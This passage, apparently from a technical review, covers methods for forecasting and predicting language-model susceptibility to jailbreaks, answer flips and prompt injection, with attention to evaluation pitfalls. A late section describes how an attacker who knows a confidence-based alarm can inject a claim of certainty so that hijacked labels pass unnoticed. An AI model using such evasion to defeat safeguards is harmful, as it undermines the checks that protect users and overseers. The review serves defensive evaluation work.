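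Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same kind of model but give each new trial to the input with the fewest successes so far. Inputs where attacks succeed easily therefore soon stop receiving trials. In simulations with one very hard input among many easy ones, this gave much better forecasts than equal allocation. On their real datasets, they found the benefit difficult to isolate. They also note that the method assumes a fixed success rate on each input, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

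### The worst of many queries

A developer may instead want to extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled reply shows a given unwanted behaviour. They mostly use the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives it exactly. From m evaluation queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries:

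1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high, from about 1/m for the highest to 10/m for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = cψ + d.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where the score is ψ = −(log n + d)/c.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

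The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold then falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ at one in 100 and 10⁻⁴ at one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and along this line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

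Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using up to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within an order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

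The method forecasts how bad the worst query will be, but it can't identify that query. A developer might learn that one of the next 100,000 queries will probably have an elicitation probability near 2%, but would have to score all of them to find it. Scoring takes one pass per query if the behaviour is a fixed sentence. When Jones and colleagues counted any reply containing the key information, they had to sample 100 or 500 replies to each query.

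*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the sources of error in the forecast. Random noise in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, and curvature in the true relationship can make it too high or too low. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. For example, if one query in 1,000 is particularly dangerous, an evaluation set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 10,000 deployment queries will contain about ten.

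Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. On real user prompts marked as toxic, their forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because all their queries about a given topic came from one generator following one set of instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores follow the line, which helps a developer but not someone testing a finished model.

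### Trials compared with passive signals

How much a tester can learn from a trial depends on how often the manipulation works. Suppose a tester ranks inputs by their number of successes in two invented sets. In the first set, the manipulation succeeds on 70% of attempts for half of the inputs and 30% for the other half. In the second, it succeeds on 1% of attempts for half of the inputs and never for the rest.

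| Trials per input | AUROC, 70% against 30% | AUROC, 1% against 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In the first set, a single trial does about as well as the probe Luo and colleagues trained on varied jailbreaks (0.725), and five trials do much better. In the second set, five trials are nearly useless. A passive signal, such as the text or the activations, could in principle do better there because it doesn't depend on the rare event happening during the test.

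A trial requires generating a full reply and judging it, while a probe needs only one pass over the prompt. But training a probe takes hundreds of judged attacks, so it is worthwhile only if the tester has many more inputs to rank. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 samples. That is far too few for rare failures, because a failure rate as high as 6% is still plausible after 50 samples with no failures.

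Testers with access to a model's weights can estimate small rates from fewer replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from a copy of the model steered to comply more often. They correct for the steering by weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If 20% of the copy's replies are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original, the original's rate is 0.02%. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) pursues the same goal using only the original model, by directing more of the sampling to informative partial replies.

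A precise rate for one wording may not apply to another. When Angell and colleagues had each request reworded 25 times without attempting a jailbreak, the estimated rates often shifted by orders of magnitude. On one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most harmful rewording. Their forecasts of the worst rate among unseen queries were accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the queries used to make the forecasts and the unseen ones.

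Forecasts can also combine trials with passive signals. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, with no jailbreak added. They first sampled five replies to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no unsafe reply in 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
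| Of these, prompts with an unsafe reply in the 150 | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| The same share among the tenth ranked riskiest from their text | 40.8% | 7.1% |

The five trials produced very few false alarms. Of the 771 prompts that drew an unsafe reply from Qwen in the first run, 764 did so again in the second. But the trials identified only about half of the prompts that failed in the longer run, and about a quarter for Gemma.

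Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the rest with a classifier trained on the text of other prompts and their five outcomes. A simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen. Its top tenth contained 2.40 times as many failures as a random tenth, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. Trials on some inputs can therefore help forecast failures on others, even when none of the inputs being ranked has failed so far.

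It is less clear that a tester should collect so many replies to so few prompts. Collecting five replies to every prompt and 150 more to each of the tenth ranked riskiest for Qwen would take about 102,000 replies and expose 972 failing prompts. Spreading the same number of replies evenly would give 18 per prompt and expose about 1,070, by a rough interpolation between the published counts for 5 and 150 replies. The ranking might be more useful for deciding which prompts get 30 replies and which get ten.

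Counting a prompt as failed after one unsafe reply in 150 also magnifies errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, 14% of prompts that never produce an unsafe reply would appear to fail. The choice of judge can matter more than the number of trials. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which automated judge graded the replies.

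## How a predictor's score changes under stricter tests

Most published scores for predicting flips, jailbreaks and steering come from test inputs that closely resemble the ones the predictor was fitted on. The same predictor can score much lower on less similar inputs. The table lists six tests, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What the tester holds out | What no longer helps the predictor |
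|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random prompts | Memorising single prompts |
| New questions | Every version of a question | Recognising the question |
| New topics | Whole subjects or datasets | The vocabulary and format of one source |
| New manipulations | A type of hint or attack, or a steering concept | Knowing which manipulations are strong |
| New models | A model or a family of models | The quirks of one model |
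| Informed attacker | Attacks written to defeat the predictor | Any signal the attacker can change |

Few studies of susceptibility go beyond the second test, so much of the evidence below comes from related problems, such as predicting whether an answer is correct or detecting an attack. Those studies are useful for their test designs, but the drops in score they measured may not carry over to susceptibility.

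### Recognising a question from its other versions

Suppose a tester adds three hints to each of four questions, and a random split puts one version of each question in the test set.

| Question about | Professor's hint (fitting) | Friend's hint (fitting) | Dog's hint (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| glaciers | flip | flip | flip |
| tariffs | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| enzymes | flip | flip | flip |
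| sonnets | no flip | no flip | no flip |

A word-count classifier learns that "glaciers" and "enzymes" are associated with flips and that "tariffs" and "sonnets" are not. It ranks the four test prompts perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. A new question about volcanoes contains none of these words, so the classifier has no basis for predicting a flip.

Most real questions flip under some hints but not others. Suppose half of the questions flip under 80% of hints, the other half flip under 20%, and each question has five hinted versions. A predictor that only counts how many of the other four versions flipped has an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split and 0.50 on new questions. A probe can do much the same using activations.

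A grouped split fixes this by putting all versions of a question, along with any near-duplicates, on the same side of the split. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in documents, describes a split of 40,000 documents that never separates an attack from its near-duplicate. By contrast, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a random split in which 70.1% of the test rows began with the same 50 characters as a row used for fitting, and the detector's accuracy was 100%.

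### New questions and new topics

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on new questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, then each was shown the other four answers and could change its own. For the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers used the first round to predict which copies would adopt another's answer. The AUROC was 0.804 when whole questions were held out from training.

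That label includes many changes that the other answers may not have caused. When the researchers merely asked the copies to reconsider, 37% of answers changed. The label also doesn't distinguish corrections from mistakes. The AUROC was 0.661 for changes from a right answer to another copy's wrong one, which made up 9.6% of cases.

The grouped split itself made little difference here. A related predictor, for copies that were right at first and kept their answer after reconsidering, scored 0.793 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.784 with questions grouped. It used only eight features, such as the number of copies that agreed with the answer, and eight numbers are unlikely to identify a question. A probe that uses thousands of activations could identify questions more easily, so grouping could lower its score much more.

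Nearly all of the signal came from the other copies' answers, and without those features the AUROC was 0.479. Hao and colleagues call them peer-pressure features, but the peers are reruns of the same model, so a split among them means both that a copy faces more opposition and that GPT-4o is unsure of the question. This experiment can't separate the two.

The drop was larger in a study of LLM judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models rate 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles on four qualities, then used the text to predict which ratings would be hard for the models but easy for people. They report average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Guessing would score the base rate, which is 0.233 here.

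| Held out | Average precision | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.341 | 0.108 |
| Whole summaries | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Whole articles, with all their summaries | 0.289 | 0.056 |

About half of the gain disappeared when the classifier was tested on articles that weren't in its fitting data. Holding out only summaries reduced the gain little, because the fitting data still included other summaries of the same articles. A susceptibility dataset with several questions about one passage would have the same problem, so the tester should keep each passage's questions together when splitting the data.

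New questions can still resemble the training questions if they come from the same dataset. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUROC, depending on the model, when tested on datasets they had not been trained on. The official test sets that came with some of the datasets did not reveal this problem; a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.997 on them. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

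Combining several signals can make this problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses a combination of six confidence signals, fitted on one maths benchmark, to predict whether answers are correct. Over all five benchmarks, including the one used for fitting, the combination scored 0.0118 higher on average than agreement between repeated answers. On the other four benchmarks alone, it scored 0.0003 lower.

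### New manipulations and new models

The injection detector's accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of its training data. Probes for jailbreak success also did worse on unseen attack types, as did classifiers for steering on unseen concepts.

A new manipulation may differ from the old one only in wording. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares a standard script for pressuring a model with twelve other scripts by two writers. Answers collapsed less often under the new scripts, by an average of 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A predictor calibrated on the standard script would predict far too many flips on the new ones. It might still rank the questions correctly, but these averages can't show whether it would, and each model's figure is based on only 23 to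 37 questions. The required form of the reply can also affect rankings. Huang and Zhang found almost unrelated rankings for two kinds of user pressure, but the rankings became more similar when the models had to answer yes or no.

A predictor applied to a new model can also keep its ranking accuracy but lose its calibration. Althoubi fitted the six-signal predictor of correctness on one family of models and applied it to other families. In five of six transfers, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 for predictors fitted and tested on the same family. But for one pair of families, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy grew from 0.097 to 0.343. Someone who reuses a predictor on another model should at least reset its threshold.

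Some signals reverse direction even within one model. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's answers were more likely to be correct when the model gave the final answer token a high probability. With reasoning switched on, a high probability instead lowered the fitted predictor's estimate that the answer was correct. Althoubi suggests that after reasoning, the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning has already settled the answer. The signal did not reverse in the larger Qwen model.

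### Weak baselines and shuffled labels

A predictor can pass a grouped split and still rely on something trivial. One way to check for this is to fit deliberately weak predictors, or baselines, on the same data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fix three baselines in advance in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. One uses only the length of the text, another uses counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and the third uses short strings of characters. The baselines are not tuned, so their scores don't depend on how much effort went into improving them.

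In four public datasets that researchers use to check LLM judges, the task is to say which of two responses is better. Baselines that use only surface form were right for 55–67% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The designers of one dataset, RewardBench, tried to remove the influence of length by requiring that the better response be no longer than the other. As a result, always choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. For malicious prompts, *False Sense of Security* reports that simple counts of word sequences performed about as well as probes on activations.

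A permutation test checks whether the predictor's score could be due to chance. The tester repeatedly shuffles the labels, refits the predictor and scores it again. If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real labels, the p-value is 0.001. Refitting can also expose a leak. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so the scores should average about 0.5, and a higher average means that test labels are reaching the predictor.

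Chen and colleagues shuffle labels within groups of related items. For hinted questions, the right shuffle depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling labels among the five versions of one question does not change that question's flip rate, so a predictor that has learned which questions flip easily would keep much of its score and lose only its ability to tell the hints apart. To test whether a predictor can identify easily flipped questions, the tester should move each question's whole set of labels to another question. On the random split in the earlier example, the predictor that counts flips would still score 0.78 after this second shuffle, which would expose the leak.

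Neither method detects every confound. For example, a probe that has only learned to detect hard questions would pass the permutation test and could easily beat a word-count baseline.

### Hedging words and the length of the answer

Response length needs a separate check because many features grow with it. A long response contains more hedging words, digits and sentences than a short one. Models also tend to write more on problems they get wrong, so any feature that grows with length can seem to predict errors.

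Althoubi counted hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems. Fewer hedges predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then removed the effect of length by residualising: predicting each answer's hedge count from its length and subtracting that prediction from the actual count. For example, if answers of 2,000 words usually contain 12 hedges, one with 15 scores +3. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, so nearly all of the apparent signal had come from length.

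Length is a legitimate predictor if it is known when the forecast is made, but it seems to transfer poorly. In all eight model configurations that Althoubi tested, its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on new benchmarks.

It is also worth testing whether a predictor of flips still works after the effect of answer length is removed. In an earlier study, first answers were longer on the questions where models later gave way to an argument, so a count of almost any common word in those answers might appear to predict susceptibility. However, if answers are long because the question is hard, removing the effect of length also removes useful information about difficulty. Reporting the score of length alone beside the score of the full predictor avoids having to decide which part of the signal is real.

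### Attackers who know about the predictor

A predictor that guards a deployed system has to work against people who try to defeat it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested a common safeguard for models that sort text into categories. The safeguard raises an alarm when the model's confidence in its label is low. Because it uses the model's output after an attack, it detects hijacked labels rather than predicting which inputs are susceptible.

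Three language models sorted news articles into four topics, and an attacker who could write part of an article tried to change its label. Hijacked labels usually had lower confidence than clean ones, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. The researchers then used separate clean articles to set an alarm threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What the attacker knows | Hijacked labels that raise no alarm | Attempts that succeed without an alarm |
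|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the safeguard | 36–73% | 14–40% |
| That it uses confidence | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| The same, with access to the model's probabilities | at least 98% | 98–100% |

(The ranges cover three models and, in the first two rows, two sets of articles. The first column of the last row follows from the second, since an unnoticed success is a hijacked label without an alarm.)

Even an attacker who knows nothing often succeeds, because the alarm responds only to the least confident answers. Keeping false alarms near 5% meant setting its threshold at 62–72% confidence in one of the runs. The models were nearly certain of their labels for most clean articles, so a hijacked label with 73% confidence is unusually uncertain but still raises no alarm.

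At the second level, the attacker also wrote that the label was certain. This required no access to the model and raised the typical confidence of hijacked labels to between 96% and 99%. The AUROC was still between 0.65 and 0.78, well above chance, but on the model with an AUROC of 0.78, the safeguard caught only one of 187 hijacked labels. If the confidence scores had been normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to catching about 24% of them at the same false-alarm rate. This kind of estimate can be badly wrong when scores for clean inputs pile up at one end of the scale.

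Asking a second language model did not help, because it gave the same wrong label for at least 99% of these hijacked articles. Telling the model in the system prompt to treat the article purely as data worked better, and the attack that claimed certainty then changed only 1–3% of labels.

An attacker can probably influence many other predictors. Jailbreak probes respond to a prompt that the attacker wrote, and word counts are even easier to change. When a tester uses a predictor only to choose which questions to attack, nobody is trying to fool it, so a failure at this level is little evidence about how well it works for that use.

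### The precision of an AUROC

Small test sets make all of these scores uncertain. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, with n₁ susceptible and n₀ resistant inputs, is

SE = √[(A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (n₁n₀)]

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the approximate chance that two random susceptible inputs both outrank the same resistant one, and Q₂ is the chance that one susceptible input outranks two resistant ones.

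| Susceptible inputs | Resistant inputs | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.02 |

If half of 44 inputs are susceptible to manipulation, a measured AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with true values from about 0.60 to 0.90. If only four are susceptible, the same score is compatible with chance. Drops between tests are even less certain. If a predictor scores 0.85 on one set of 44 inputs and 0.75 on a stricter set of the same size, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.095, so it could easily be noise.

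The formula assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't suit data with several versions of each question. The tester can instead resample whole questions with replacement, as Hu and colleagues did, recompute the AUROC each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. Yao and colleagues resampled whole articles in the same way. For one of the two specialised classifiers they also tested, 216 hijacked labels came from only 34 articles. Comparing those labels with clean labels for the same articles gave an AUROC of 0.70, with a range from 0.56 to 0.85.

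Thresholds also have sampling error. When the researchers repeatedly set the alarm threshold for one model using 100 random clean articles, the share of hijacked labels the alarm missed ranged from 24% to 64%.

### The minimum to report

Chen and colleagues offer a checklist for people who validate LLM judges, which includes the best weak baseline and a permutation test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of injection detectors that uses one fixed threshold with few false alarms and holds out whole datasets. For susceptibility, a claim that someone can predict which inputs will give way should include at least:

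1. the model, the manipulation and the moment of the forecast, with the number of runs behind each label and the rate of changed answers without the manipulation;
2. what the test held out, with all versions of a question on the same side of the split;
3. the AUROC, with an interval from resampling whole questions;
4. the base rate, and the precision and recall at a threshold set on other data;
5. the scores of length alone and of word counts on the same split, and the average score after shuffling the labels;
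6. results on at least one manipulation and one model absent from fitting, or a statement that the claim covers only those tested;
7. for a predictor that will guard a deployed system, the share of successful attacks it catches when the attacker knows what it measures.
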